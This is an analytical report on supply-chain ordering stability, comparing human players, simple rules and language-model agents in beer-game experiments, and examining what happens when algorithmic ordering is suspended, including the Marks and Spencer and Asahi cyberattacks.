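The remedy is again to count the supply line. If β is 1, the delay drops out of the equation, so each week the unusual part of the order is 1 − α times what it was the week before. Any α up to 1 then brings the stock to its target without overshooting, whether deliveries take four weeks or ten. This works only if the manager counts everything she has ordered, including orders still waiting for a signature. Counting even part of the supply line helps. With a β of 0.30, the median in Sterman's experiment, the limit on α for a four-week delay rises from 0.445 to about 0.78, well above the median α of 0.28. Li and Dörfler reached a similar result with a different model, in which the vendor settles fastest by giving full weight to both stock and supply line, provided that goods don't spoil and suppliers deliver in full.

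Long delays still cause problems at full weight. When demand is unpredictable, a longer lead time always makes stock vary more, according to *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), because the shop has to order further ahead. Under the order-up-to rule, a longer lead time may either increase or reduce the variation in orders, depending on the pattern of demand.

### Beyond a single shop

The calculation covers one stage with a supplier that never runs out. In a chain, a supplier that runs out delivers late, which lengthens the delay just when its customer is trying hardest to restock. Croson and colleagues' simulations suggest that this extra delay matters. They gave all four stages the median values from their constant-demand experiment, an α of 0.47 and a β of 0.08. For a single shop with a reliable supplier and a four-week lead time, the limit on α at that β is about 0.50, so the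 swings would slowly die out. In the four-stage simulation, they grew throughout the 48 weeks. Orders first peaked at 6 cases for the retailer, 8 for the wholesaler, 13 for the distributor and 16 for the factory. Reducing α to 0.28 at every stage cut these peaks to 5, 7, 9 and 10, and total costs fell by 19%. Unreliable supply is probably only part of the explanation, since each simulated stage also revised its forecast in response to the orders it received.

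The equation also stops being valid when it gives a negative order, which first happens in week 9 of the worked example, when the result is −1. If the shop could return beer to the wholesaler, its stock would peak at about 22 cases in week 23 instead of 20, and each later peak would be higher still. Because it can't, the swings stop growing and become a steady cycle. A firm can therefore use the limit of 0.445 to predict whether small swings will die out, but the limit is little help in predicting how large they will eventually get. *Stability Analysis and Stabilization Strategies for Linear Supply Chains* draws the same distinction. In one of its simulations, taking account of stock further down the chain led to larger swings, contrary to what the linear analysis had predicted.

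With several stages, the floor at zero can also produce chaos, in which a fixed rule with no randomness generates swings that never repeat and depend heavily on tiny differences at the start. In *Coping with Complexity*, Mosekilde, Larsen and Sterman fitted an ordering rule to people's decisions in a simplified production and distribution chain. Simulations of the rule produced many kinds of complex behaviour as they changed its parameters. Thomsen and others extended this work. Croson and colleagues summarise the general finding that a high α combined with a low β can lead to chaos, and that people who underweight the supply line can make the chain more stable by reacting less strongly to shortfalls. In *Nonlinear dynamic phenomena in the beer model*, Mosekilde and Laugesen (2007) traced the complexity to the rule that orders and stocks can't be negative. Between those limits the model is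 linear, but crossing one can turn a regular cycle directly into a chaotic one.

A related experiment suggests that such values of α and β occur in people's actual decisions. Sterman (1988), in *Deterministic Chaos in an Experimental Economic System*, asked 49 people, including several company presidents, to order machinery for an industry that makes machinery. Outside demand rose once, from 450 units to 500. In a typical game, the player built up capacity to more than 1,600 units, when about 556 would have been enough. Only four people reached a stable position within the 36 periods. Sterman then simulated the rule he had estimated for each person. About 40% of the rules never settled, and some of these produced regular cycles and others chaos.

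A shop is probably less prone to this than a machinery maker, whose orders for its own use add to the demand it has to meet. The chaos appeared in long simulations with fixed rules, whereas a person whose warehouse kept filling up and emptying would presumably try something else. A more modest, practical concern is that if a chain's fallback rules were close to the unstable range, a firm could not rely on one simulation to predict its orders week by week, because a small change in the starting stock might give a different path.

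Some evidence suggests that people are steadier than the linear rule implies. In *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply*, another beer game experiment, players also ignored the supply line, but they limited the size of their adjustments. They aimed for more stock than they needed and approached that level cautiously. For example, a manager who never ordered more than two cases above her sales could add at most eight extra cases before the first of them arrived, however short of stock she felt.

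People also improve with practice. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez had 20 people play the distributor in 20 games of 52 weeks each, with a computer in the other three roles. The average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the last. Half of the players thought aloud during these three games, and they mentioned the supply line about three times as often in the last as in the first. This counts against the idea that people can't manage delays. But 20 games contain 1,040 weekly decisions, which would take 20 years for someone who orders one product once a week. A buyer responsible for hundreds of products would make that many decisions much sooner, but would still wait weeks to see the result of each one.

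In a second experiment, Fu and Gonzalez made a simpler change by removing most of the information from the screen. They left only the distributor's own stock and backlog, the supply line, the wholesaler's order and the demand facing the retailer. New players' average cost in their first game was 218 instead of 372.

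## What algorithmic coordination contributes while it runs

Part of the disturbance after a suspension comes from the switch itself. But if orders keep swinging more than they did before, the software must have been steadying them. Researchers can test for this steadying effect without suspending anything, by having people, software or a mixture of the two run the same supply chain. Simple ordering rules do well in these tests, while language models give much more mixed results.

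### Guessing what the others will do

In the game that Croson and colleagues ran with constant, known demand, several players realised that everyone should order four cases a week, but wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that they didn't expect their teammates to do so. A retailer tried to keep four cases in reserve for a supply failure, and a distributor ordered ten to be ready for a large order. One player in the factory role complained that "my teammates' orders would jump from 6 to 200 and back to 4".

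Croson and colleagues call this problem coordination risk. It arises when people's separate decisions produce a joint result and none of them knows for certain what rule the others are following. Players may not know the best rule, or whether their teammates know it. Even when everybody knows it, they may doubt that the others will apply it correctly. A better sales forecast wouldn't have helped these players, because they already had a perfect one.

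Precautions against coordination risk can cause the problems they are meant to prevent. Every stage in this version starts with no stock, so a player who wants a reserve has to order more than four cases for a while. The supplier has no stock either, so the extra order puts the supplier into backlog. The supplier then orders more to cover a real shortage, and the next stage up sees another increase in orders that it can't explain.

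Software could reduce both kinds of doubt. A program that follows a published rule is predictable, and it won't panic or misread the instructions.

### People with automated partners

Croson and colleagues tested how much this matters by running three versions of the game, each with 40 people, nearly all undergraduates. Demand was constant and known in all three, and every game lasted 48 weeks. In the baseline, ten teams of four played without help. In the informed version, the researchers told ten new teams before they started that the order-up-to rule would minimise their costs, and gave them the right targets. The announcement was public, so each player knew that the others had heard it. In the automated version, each person heard the same announcement but played with three computer partners, and knew that all three would follow the rule. Ten people played each role in this version.

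| | Baseline | Informed | Automated partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median standard deviation of people's orders, all roles | 15.7 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Retailers only | 3.9 | 2.5 | – |
| Median correction rate, α | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Median supply-line weight, β | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Stability limit on α at that β, four-week lead time | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Announcing the rule cut the typical swing by about two-thirds and the median team's cost from $9,151 to $3,396. The bullwhip effect remained, with swings still growing along the chain. A stage's orders varied more than those of the stage below it in 83% of cases, compared with 79% in the baseline.

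Two baseline teams and five people with automated partners placed extreme orders and are excluded from these figures. One excluded team's wholesaler ordered 30,000 cases in a single week. Including everyone raises the baseline standard deviation from 15.7 to 20.9 but leaves the informed group's at 5.4, so the exclusions understate the benefit of the announcement.

The fall from 15.7 to 1.7 exaggerates how much automated partners steadied the people who played with them. A wholesaler whose retailer is a computer receives an order for four cases every week, so the only swings she faces are the ones she causes. Retailers in the other versions are a fairer comparison because they also faced steady demand. The people with automated partners had a median of 1.7, against 3.9 for baseline retailers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Informed retailers had a median of 2.5, which was not significantly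 different from 1.7, so the experiment doesn't establish that automated partners are better for a retailer than human partners who have heard the rule.

Automation probably does more for the chain as a whole, because the automated stages don't amplify changes in orders. If a human wholesaler suddenly orders ten cases, a distributor that follows the order-up-to rule with a fixed target also orders ten, and so does the factory. A nervous human distributor might order 15. The order-up-to rule needs only a subtraction each week, so suspending AI but not ordinary software would leave this steadying effect in place.

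The announcement and the automated partners changed people's behaviour little. In the baseline, 72% of players ordered something other than four cases before anything had gone wrong, usually in the first week. The figure was 75% in the informed version and 69% among people with automated partners. Only nine of the 40 people with automated partners ordered four cases every week. The supply-line weight also stayed very low, and the differences between the versions were not significant.

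The correction rate may have changed more. People who knew the rule, or trusted their partners, seem to have reacted less strongly when they were short of stock. The baseline medians are just inside the stability limit, and with them each peak in a single shop's stock would be about 84% as high above the target as the previous peak. With the informed players' medians, each peak would be about 14% as high as the one before, so the swings would be almost over after one cycle.

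These calculations are tentative. Croson and colleagues estimated α and β separately for each player, and the two were almost unrelated, so a player with the median α usually didn't have the median β. Both ranged from 0 to 1 among baseline players, some of whom were presumably well over the limit. The differences in α between the versions also were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

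Different people played each version, and nobody lost automated partners midway. The experiment therefore compares chains with and without automated coordination but does not measure what happens when that coordination stops. A player whose automated partners were replaced by people in week 24 might stay calm out of habit, or she might trust the newcomers less than a baseline player would, having just seen how smoothly the game can go. An experiment that made this change halfway through would be cheap to run and much more like a real suspension.

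Experienced staff might also cope better than students. Croson and Donohue ran their beer game informally with members of a logistics managers' association, using randomly varying demand. The variance of orders rose by factors of 1.14, 1.55 and 1.31 from one stage to the next, compared with 1.73, 2.11 and 1.48 for students. But 15 of the 16 managers gave less weight to their supply line than to their stock. Only four teams were usable, and many of the managers already knew the game, so this is weak evidence that professionals would manage a fallback well.

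### Seeing the rest of the chain

Software that carries information between stages might steady orders even if people make every decision. Croson and Donohue tested this with 88 students in 22 teams. All the players knew that customers bought between zero and eight cases a week, with each number equally likely. Half the teams also saw a chart of the stock and backlog at all four stages, which the computer updated every week.

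The chart helped mainly at the top of the chain. The average variance of orders was 52% lower for distributors and 37% lower for factories, but only 6% lower for retailers and 9% lower for wholesalers. Even with the chart, 42 of the 44 players underweighted the supply line. Croson and Donohue suggest that the distributors and factories used the chart to anticipate orders, since they could see a customer running low before the order reached them. If they are right, a suspension that removed this information would do the most damage at the stages furthest from the shops and might barely affect retailers.

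The size of the benefit is uncertain. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a later repeat of the experiment at two American universities. Sharing stock data lowered the median variance of orders from 30.9 to 19.8 at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. At the University of Texas at Dallas, it fell only from 20.5 to 17.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

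Sharing retail sales data can make a supply chain perform worse. *Supply Chain Decision Making* (Steckel, Gupta and Banerji, 2004) found that shorter delays made a simulated beer supply chain more efficient, but that sharing retail sales data helped only with some patterns of demand. When demand kept changing, as in a gradual S-shaped rise, the sales data could distract players from the orders they had just received and from their own supply line.

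Language models have shown a similar weakness. When Long and colleagues gave AI agents in the beer game the current week's customer demand, costs fell by between 7% and 38% for all four models tested. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility cut costs by 69% for GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, but more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone. Losing a data feed therefore does not always reduce coordination, and a firm would have to test which feeds its staff and software use well.

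### Language models in all four roles

Croson and colleagues programmed the automated partners in their experiment to follow the best rule, but a language model has to work out what to order. Long and colleagues put one agent in each of the four roles, all using the same model, and ran 30 games of 25 weeks for each model. Customer demand doubled in week 5, as in Sterman's games. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, from 12 classes over three years, who had played under the same conditions.

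The earlier models' costs were roughly twice the students'. Newer models did better than the students, with costs 33% lower for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 77% lower for Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. The best combination of model, instructions, shared data and spending limits reduced costs by 80%.

Taken literally, an 80% saving means that handing this chain to students would multiply its costs by five. A real firm's costs would probably rise less, because its staff would know the products and it could fall back on a simple rule. The simple rule is therefore as important a benchmark as the students.

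Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) make this comparison for much more recent models in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. Their chain has an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. Orders are daily, and customer demand again varies between zero and eight. They tested two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI against the order-up-to rule and a rule that uses Sterman's average estimates of how people order. Each chain faced the same ten sequences of customer demand. The results below are for normal weather.

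| Who places the orders | Cost over 40 days | Share of supply line counted |
|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule | 593 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 27% or less |
| Human-like rule | 1,284 | 34% |

The cost of a suspension would depend almost entirely on the fallback. Replacing Terra with people who ordered like Sterman's players would roughly double the cost. Replacing any of the four models with the order-up-to rule would cut costs by between 4% (for Terra) and 44% (for Sonnet). But the rule had an advantage because Joo and colleagues had set its targets for a pattern of demand that never changed. A fixed target would do worse in a market where sales rise and fall.

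All four models steadied the supply chain, and their orders had a lower variance than customer demand at every stage. Under the human-like rule, the factory's orders had 3.76 times the variance of customer demand, and under the order-up-to rule the ratio was between 1.06 and 1.19 at every stage. Even Sonnet's orders were smooth, although its retailer and factory agents ordered more when they had more on the way. This was probably because Sonnet corrected less than a tenth of any shortfall each day, and correcting slowly compensates for failing to account for orders already on the way. Its chain was expensive mainly because it held too much stock.

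Other tests have gone less well. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had three smaller models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna) run a four-company supply chain for 12 periods. Without any disruption, the variance of the retailer's orders averaged 7 to 18 times that of customer demand, depending on the model, and the variance for the supplier at the top of the chain averaged 13 to 130 times. A rule that passed on each order it received kept the ratio at 1 or below and still met all customer demand.

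Much of this variation came from ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in roughly half of their decisions and then placed large orders to catch up, even though frequent small orders would have cost no more. These results may differ from Joo and colleagues' because the models were smaller or because they had less information. Joo and colleagues' agents knew the exact distribution of demand and could see their whole history, whereas Amar's agents saw only the last six periods. Either way, a model that steadies one supply chain won't necessarily steady another.

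Amar's experiment also accidentally included a kind of suspension. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and eight of Luna's failed because they hit rate limits or the model ran out of space for its answer. The simulation recorded each failure as an order of zero. Amar concludes that these missing orders inflated the measured bullwhip effect. The lesson for a firm is to decide in advance what its purchasing system should do when the software sends no order. Repeating the last normal order would usually be safer than ordering zero.

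Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of giving only one stage a stronger model. They used DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 as the weaker models and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 as the stronger ones, and ran each arrangement 32 times. All four models underweighted the supply line. Giving the wholesaler, distributor or factory a stronger model lowered that stage's costs but raised the chain's total costs. The chain did best when every stage had the stronger model and could see the others' stock.

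Jiang and colleagues describe the agents as self-interested, but their version of the game rewarded each agent for reducing its own costs, so some selfishness was to be expected. Separate firms have the same incentive. In this experiment, withdrawing the stronger model from one upstream company would have lowered the chain's total costs but raised that company's own.

### Different orders from the same position

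A model with a low average cost can still have occasional very bad games. Long and colleagues kept customer demand and instructions the same in every game for a given model, but the results varied widely.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |
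| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

The underlying pattern is called the agent bullwhip. It is measured by the variance, across all 30 games, of the orders that one stage placed in the same week. For Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 were nearly the same in every game, while those of the distributor and factory differed greatly from game to game. The differences also grew from week to week. If a wholesaler orders two extra cases in one game, it has more stock the following week, so its next order changes too, and the distributor has to respond to both orders.

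The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders vary from week to week within one game. To separate the two, Long and colleagues divide the total variance of an order, q, into a part that comes from customer demand, D, and a part that comes from the agents:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first term measures how much the average order changes when customers buy differently, and the second measures how much orders differ between games with identical customer purchases. Long and colleagues had customers always buy four cases, which makes the first term zero, and the orders still spread out along the chain and over time. Croson and colleagues' baseline players had also produced swings under constant demand, so agents of this kind can bring back some of the coordination risk that a predictable program removes.

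The instability was more than random noise in the model's answers. Long and colleagues had the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the games still varied just as much. They conclude that the model had no stable ordering policy for the repeated answers to converge on.

A spending limit worked better. It capped agents' spending at the equivalent of twice total customer demand, which blocked the huge orders they sometimes placed after running out of stock. Costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper reports a saving of 3% in one section and 22% in another. The section with the 22% figure also reports that variation between games fell from 26% to 12% of the average cost. Because the limit is a simple check on each order, a firm could keep it in place during a suspension and apply it to its human buyers.

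Further training helped the most. Long and colleagues simulated groups of games with random demand and adjusted the model to make the decisions from the cheaper games more likely. They trained a single model on the combined experience of all four stages, then gave each stage its own copy. This reduced Qwen's average cost by 40%, and its most expensive game after training cost less than its average game before. But when they trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training.

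Independent companies seldom share their costs, so the kind of training that succeeded is more realistic inside one company that controls several stages. Such a company would also have the most to lose from a suspension. In a chain of separate firms that each use an untrained model, a suspension might remove as much instability as it caused.

### When algorithms make the same mistake

An algorithm can steady each firm that uses it and still make the whole market less steady if all the firms make the same mistake at once. According to Ma (2024), in *IMF official delivers stark warning on AI’s potential*, Gita Gopinath, then second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, warned in a May 2024 speech that firms might let AI decide how much to stock and produce, and that models trained on "stale data" could then make major errors and set off a cascade of supply chain breakdowns. Gopinath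 also described AI systems in financial markets all selling risky assets at once, treating the fall in prices as confirmation, and selling more. Something similar could happen with orders if many firms' systems mistook a general rush to restock for a rise in demand.

Suppose that 20 shops buy from one wholesaler, and that each shop's orders contain errors with variance v. If the correlation between any two shops' errors is ρ, the variance of the total error that reaches the wholesaler is

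20 × v × (1 + 19ρ)

Suppose human managers make unrelated errors with a standard deviation of two cases, so v is 4 and the total variance across 20 shops is 80. Software halves the typical error to one case, so v is 1, and the total variance falls to 20 if its errors are also unrelated. But if all 20 shops use the same software and it makes the same error in each, the total variance is 400, five times as much as with the managers, although every shop orders more accurately. Once ρ exceeds about 0.16, the wholesaler faces more variance with the software than with the managers.

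People also make shared mistakes, because they read the same news and talk to the same sales representatives. If the managers' errors had a correlation of only 0.1, their total variance would be 232, and the software would be the steadier choice for the wholesaler as long as the correlation among its own errors stayed below about 0.56. The case for suspension therefore depends on how strongly errors are correlated within each group. The standard beer game can't measure this, because each supplier has only one customer.

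The randomness that makes language models unreliable within one chain might help when several shops share a wholesaler. Two shops that use the same model may place different orders from the same position, and some of those differences would cancel out at the wholesaler. Shops that share a conventional forecasting program and have similar data would repeat one another's errors almost exactly. The wholesaler is therefore affected mainly by the errors that all copies of a model share, since these don't cancel out.

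Joo and colleagues' typhoon experiment suggests that this shared part can be large. Their agents received a warning that the import port had a 50% chance of closing for three days, and four days later an update raised or lowered that chance. It made sense for only the importer to order a little extra, because the port didn't directly supply anyone further down the chain. In the runs where the update raised the chance, a benchmark chain in which only the importer stocked up, by the expected shortage, ordered 14 extra units in total during the warning. Terra ordered 12.5, but Sol ordered 25.7, Sonnet 33.1 and Opus 46.8, because the retailers and wholesalers in those three chains also stocked up. The models came from two competing companies, yet three of the four made the same kind of mistake.

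On average, the warning raised costs in all four AI chains, although for Terra and Sol the increase could have been due to chance. Costs rose most in Sonnet's chain, where the wholesaler ordered so much that it drained the importer's stock. When the port closed after the storm update, the importer's backlog was three times what it would have been without the warning. A chain that had switched to a fixed order-up-to rule before the warning would have avoided these losses. It is unclear whether people would have done so, since the study had no human players.

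A suspension after the warning would have been much less useful. The agents placed most of their extra orders in the first four days, before the update, and could not cancel them. In the 12 days after it became clear that the port would stay open, their chains carried between 1.3 and 3.8 times as much surplus stock as the benchmark. Anyone who took over then would have inherited the surplus, some of it still in transit. People who order like Sterman's players would have counted only about a third of what was on the way.

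## The skill and capacity left when the system is off

The people who take over from an algorithm need the skill to make good decisions and the capacity to make enough of them in time. A buyer who accounts for every case already on order has the skill, but if she is responsible for 2,000 products and spends a minute on each, she needs more than four working days to review them all once. A large team of clerks could order every product on time, but many of the orders would be wrong if the clerks forgot about goods in transit.

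Researchers have studied skill by taking AI advice away from people in laboratory games. Some of the most useful evidence on capacity comes from companies that lost their computer systems to cyberattacks.

### Three games, with and without an AI plan

*Report on 'Bringing Algorithms to Practice'* (2024), by van Jaarsveld, Spiliotopoulou and Tan, describes an experiment with 150 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Each person played three games of ten rounds as the planner for a company that sold phones in the Netherlands and Germany and game computers in the Netherlands. In every round, the planner spent six tokens on components or finished products, assembled any components that had arrived, and could move phones from the Dutch market to the German one. The planner learned what customers wanted that round only after making these decisions.

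Some participants could see a neural network's plan and apply it with one click, change it or ignore it. The network had already beaten about 50 people who faced the same demand.

| Group | People | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the plan | 34 | No AI | No AI | No AI |
| Lost the plan | 39 | No AI | AI | No AI |
| Gained the plan late | 38 | No AI | No AI | AI |
| Kept the plan | 39 | No AI | AI | AI |

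The people who lost the plan improved about as much between the first and third games as those who never had it. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues found no significant difference in the total score or the share of demand that planners met. The people who had seen the plan were also no more likely to buy more finished products towards the end of a game or to allow for the delay in getting electronic parts, two useful habits they might have copied from the network.

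Comparing the people who lost the plan with those who kept it is a more direct test of a suspension. In the third game, total scores did not differ significantly between any of the four groups. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues suggest that practice and the AI plan were substitutes, so the plan helped beginners, but by the third game everyone had enough experience to do without it.

These results are reassuring but weak. In the second game, the group that later lost the plan and the group that kept it had been through the same experience, yet only one of them scored significantly better than the people without the plan. With groups of 34 and 39, the experiment was likely to detect a difference in improvement only if it was at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

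The conditions were also much easier than in a real suspension. Ten rounds is too short to forget how to plan, and the people with the plan stayed in practice because they changed it in about half the rounds. Each planner worked alone, with no other players' orders to interpret. The third game was new, so nobody had to take over the software's orders and work out what they were for.

### A number or a reason

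What people retain may depend on the kind of advice they were getting. If software tells the shop manager in the beer game to keep 16 cases in stock and on order, she can keep doing so after the software is suspended, and she will do well as long as customers buy four cases a week. If they start buying six, she needs to know that 16 cases represented four weeks' sales so that she can raise her target to 24.

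Blaettchen and Sinchaisri tested this difference in *Precise or Broad?* with an online game about driving an electric car. At each highway exit, players decided whether to stop and how much to charge, without knowing how bad the traffic ahead would be. As with ordering stock, they had to choose between many small purchases and a few large ones. Each stop added 30 minutes of game time on top of the charging, and running out of charge added 300 minutes.

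Precise advice gave players a number, such as a charge of 60%, while broad advice gave them a principle, such as charging enough for this stretch of road and the next. Both kinds of advice were based on the same optimal strategy. Players scored 1 for the fastest possible journey and 0 for the slowest.

The first study had 90 players, who received advice in three of their seven rounds. In the third advised round, in the harder of two traffic conditions, players with precise advice averaged 0.95 and those with broad advice 0.65. The precise group stayed ahead in the next round, which used the same map without advice. In the final round, on a longer map, it fell behind, scoring 0.62 against 0.70 in the harder traffic and 0.67 against 0.74 in the easier. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

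A second study, with 400 players, gives stronger evidence. After losing their advice, about half stayed on the familiar map, where the expected traffic changed in the last round. Among those who had received no explanations, players used to precise advice averaged 0.72 in that round, compared with 0.87 for players used to broad advice, a statistically significant difference. The other half switched to a longer map they had never seen, where the average was 0.86 whatever advice they had received. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri conclude that learning the principle helps when conditions change moderately, but that people struggle to apply it when the change is large.

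The loss of skill seems to have varied between players. On the familiar map, the median player with precise advice and no explanations did only 3% worse in the first round without advice than in the last round with it. Yet this group averaged 0.75 over the three rounds without advice, whereas players with precise advice had averaged 0.98 just before losing it. The gap between the median and the average suggests that a minority did very badly, perhaps by running out of charge. If buyers in a firm differed as much, most would cope and a few would place disastrous orders. A spending limit like the one Long and colleagues gave their AI agents would prevent some of those orders.

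Giving a brief reason with each precise instruction removed most of the problem, raising players' average after the advice ended from 0.75 to 0.87. A firm could add such reasons to its ordering software's instructions long before any suspension, at little cost.

Blaettchen and Sinchaisri also estimated players' goals by finding the mix that best fitted their decisions. After precise advice ended, players went back to rules of thumb and favoured simple choices, such as charging the battery fully or not at all. A shop doing the same would order in batches, either a full pallet or nothing.

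Neither study included people who never had advice, so the studies can compare two kinds of advice but can't show whether either kind left people less skilled than they would have been without it.

### Skill after years of reliance

Experiments that last an hour or so can't measure what people forget over years. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's theoretical model suggests that the problem would grow with time. Good software keeps stock within a narrow range, so the people who follow it rarely see a serious shortage or surplus and learn little about correcting one. In the model, people with broad advice make more mistakes and learn from them, and the gap in learning between them and people with more specific advice widens with every decision.

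Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's evidence of lost skill comes from aviation, where they cite work on airline pilots by Casner and colleagues (2014). In a flight simulator, the pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

If buyers are like pilots, they would remember how to place an order but might lose the habit of tracking orders that are on the way. That would be unfortunate, since most players in the beer game already undercount those orders. But the comparison may exaggerate the danger, because a pilot has to respond within seconds, while a buyer usually has time to look up a record or ask a colleague.

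### When decisions have to queue

Each player in these games had only one company or one car to think about. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues propose adding time pressure in a later experiment. In a large firm, a lack of time could do more harm than a lack of skill.

Suppose a firm needs to place 250 orders a day and its buyers can manage 200. The backlog grows by 50 orders a day. After four working weeks, 1,000 orders are waiting, and each new one waits five working days before a buyer places it. This adds a week to the lead time, which can be enough to turn shrinking swings into growing ones if the buyers ignore their supply line. If the software then comes back and sends all 1,000 orders at once, suppliers receive an extra four days' worth of orders in a single day, much of it based on old stock figures.

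Better judgement would not shorten this queue. The firm could hire more people, or it could reduce the number of decisions by dropping some products, using a fixed rule for most products, or ordering less often. If it ordered every product half as often, its buyers would need to place only 125 orders a day. But each order would be about twice as large, so suppliers would receive more uneven orders.

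### Waste at Marks and Spencer

In April 2025, after a cyberattack, the British retailer Marks and Spencer disconnected its warehouse management systems and stopped taking online orders, but kept its shops open. It had to improvise a fallback, with staff taking over forecasting, ordering and replenishment by hand, according to its *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025).

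Food sales rose 7.8% in that half year, or 2.8% by volume. But the food business's operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. The company attributes most of the fall to allocating stock manually, which increased waste, price reductions on unsold food and lost stock.

Sales and waste can rise together. Suppose two shops will sell 100 trays of sandwiches today, 70 in one and 30 in the other. Good software sends each shop roughly what it needs. A planner who doesn't know which shop will be busier might send 50 to each, so that one runs out and the other throws away 20. To make sure neither runs out, she has to send 70 to each, and 40 trays go to waste. Marks and Spencer says it protected availability for customers, which suggests it leaned towards the second approach. That approach also raises orders to the sandwich maker from 100 trays to 140 until the software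 returns.

At the previous year's margin, the food business would have made about £231 million in the half year, but it made £89 million. Part of the £142 million difference came from a new packaging levy, which cost the business £24.5 million, and from higher payroll taxes. Manual allocation and the other effects of the attack therefore cost it at most about £120 million, or 2.6% of its sales.

The waste could have come from too little skill, too little time or out-of-date stock figures. Lack of practice was probably not the main reason. The company had only finished introducing its system for forecasting, ordering and allocating food in the financial year ending March 2025, so many staff presumably remembered working without it. A firm that had depended on such a system for ten years might do worse.

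Marks and Spencer recovered quickly in food and slowly in clothing. It resumed home deliveries of clothing and homeware in June and click-and-collect in August, and had restored nearly all of its operational systems by early November. Its *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) compares each quarter's sales with those of a year earlier.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
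|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +7.1% | +8.5% | +5.5% | +7.1% |
| Fashion, home and beauty, in shops | −3.5% | −3.2% | −4.4% | +3.3% |
| Fashion, home and beauty, online | −58.5% | −29.7% | +1.0% | +6.1% |

The food margin recovered to 6.9% in the second half of the year. Because that half includes Christmas, it should be compared with the same half a year earlier, when the company's figures imply a margin of about 5.7%. The fallback was expensive, but it doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to the food business. In fashion, home and beauty, the margin fell from 12.0% to 2.7% in the first half and recovered only to 7.5% in the second, about three percentage points lower than a year earlier.

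### Asahi's shorter product list

The Japanese brewer Asahi lost its ordering and shipping systems to a cyberattack on 29 September 2025. The attack did not directly affect output at its 30 Japanese factories, but the company-wide failure forced production to stop, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Within four days, several large convenience store chains were warning of shortages (Bloomberg, *Japan Faces Beer Crunch After Cyberattack Hobbles Asahi’s Output*, 2025). The factories restarted about a week after the attack, and Asahi's staff took orders by phone, paper and fax.

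Asahi's own figures are much higher than the 10% of normal shipments reported in some accounts of the shutdown. The table shows revenue for its three main Japanese businesses as a share of revenue in the same month a year earlier. Asahi Group Holdings' *Business Progress Update in View of Delayed FY2025 Q3 Results Announcement* (2025) gives the October figures. Best's *Asahi books another monthly sales decline* (2025) gives those for November and refines the October figure for food. Asahi Group Holdings' *Asahi Group Sales Performance Overview (Dec. 2025)* (2026) gives those for December.

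| | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asahi Breweries | Over 90% | Upper 70s | Upper 70s |
| Asahi Soft Drinks | About 60% | Mid-70s | Upper 70s |
| Asahi Group Foods | Mid-70s | About 90% | Mid-90s |

Shipments of beer may have been as low as 10% of normal for a few days. If they had stayed there for the first week of October, the brewery business would have needed to sell about 13% more than usual in the rest of the month to reach 90% of its normal monthly sales. Two weeks at that level would have required 56% more. The 10% figure therefore can't describe the volume shipped over the whole month.

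The figure more likely refers to the number of different products. Just Food's *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack* (2025) reported that the beer business was shipping around 10% of its usual product lines and concentrating on core products such as Super Dry. Sales by category support this. According to Asahi Group Holdings' *Asahi Breweries Sales Performance* (2026), October sales of wine were 21% of the previous year's level, shochu (a Japanese spirit) 25% and ready-to-drink cocktails 47%, while sales of non-alcoholic drinks were unchanged.

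Asahi thus coped with its lack of capacity by making fewer kinds of decision. A few products bring in most of a brewer's revenue, so its staff could protect most of the sales by handling only a small part of the range manually. Sales of the other products suffered, which presumably hurt the firms that supply them. Strong sales of Super Dry would have done little to help a wine supplier whose orders dropped by four-fifths.

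Asahi's food business resumed taking orders by computer on 2 December, and its other two businesses did so a day later, but some restrictions on delivery times remained. The logistics system was working again in February 2026, more than four months after the attack, according to Jiji Press' *Asahi’s Beer, Quasi-Beer Sales Fall 11 Pct in Jan* (2026). That month the food business could again ship its full range, apart from some discontinued products.

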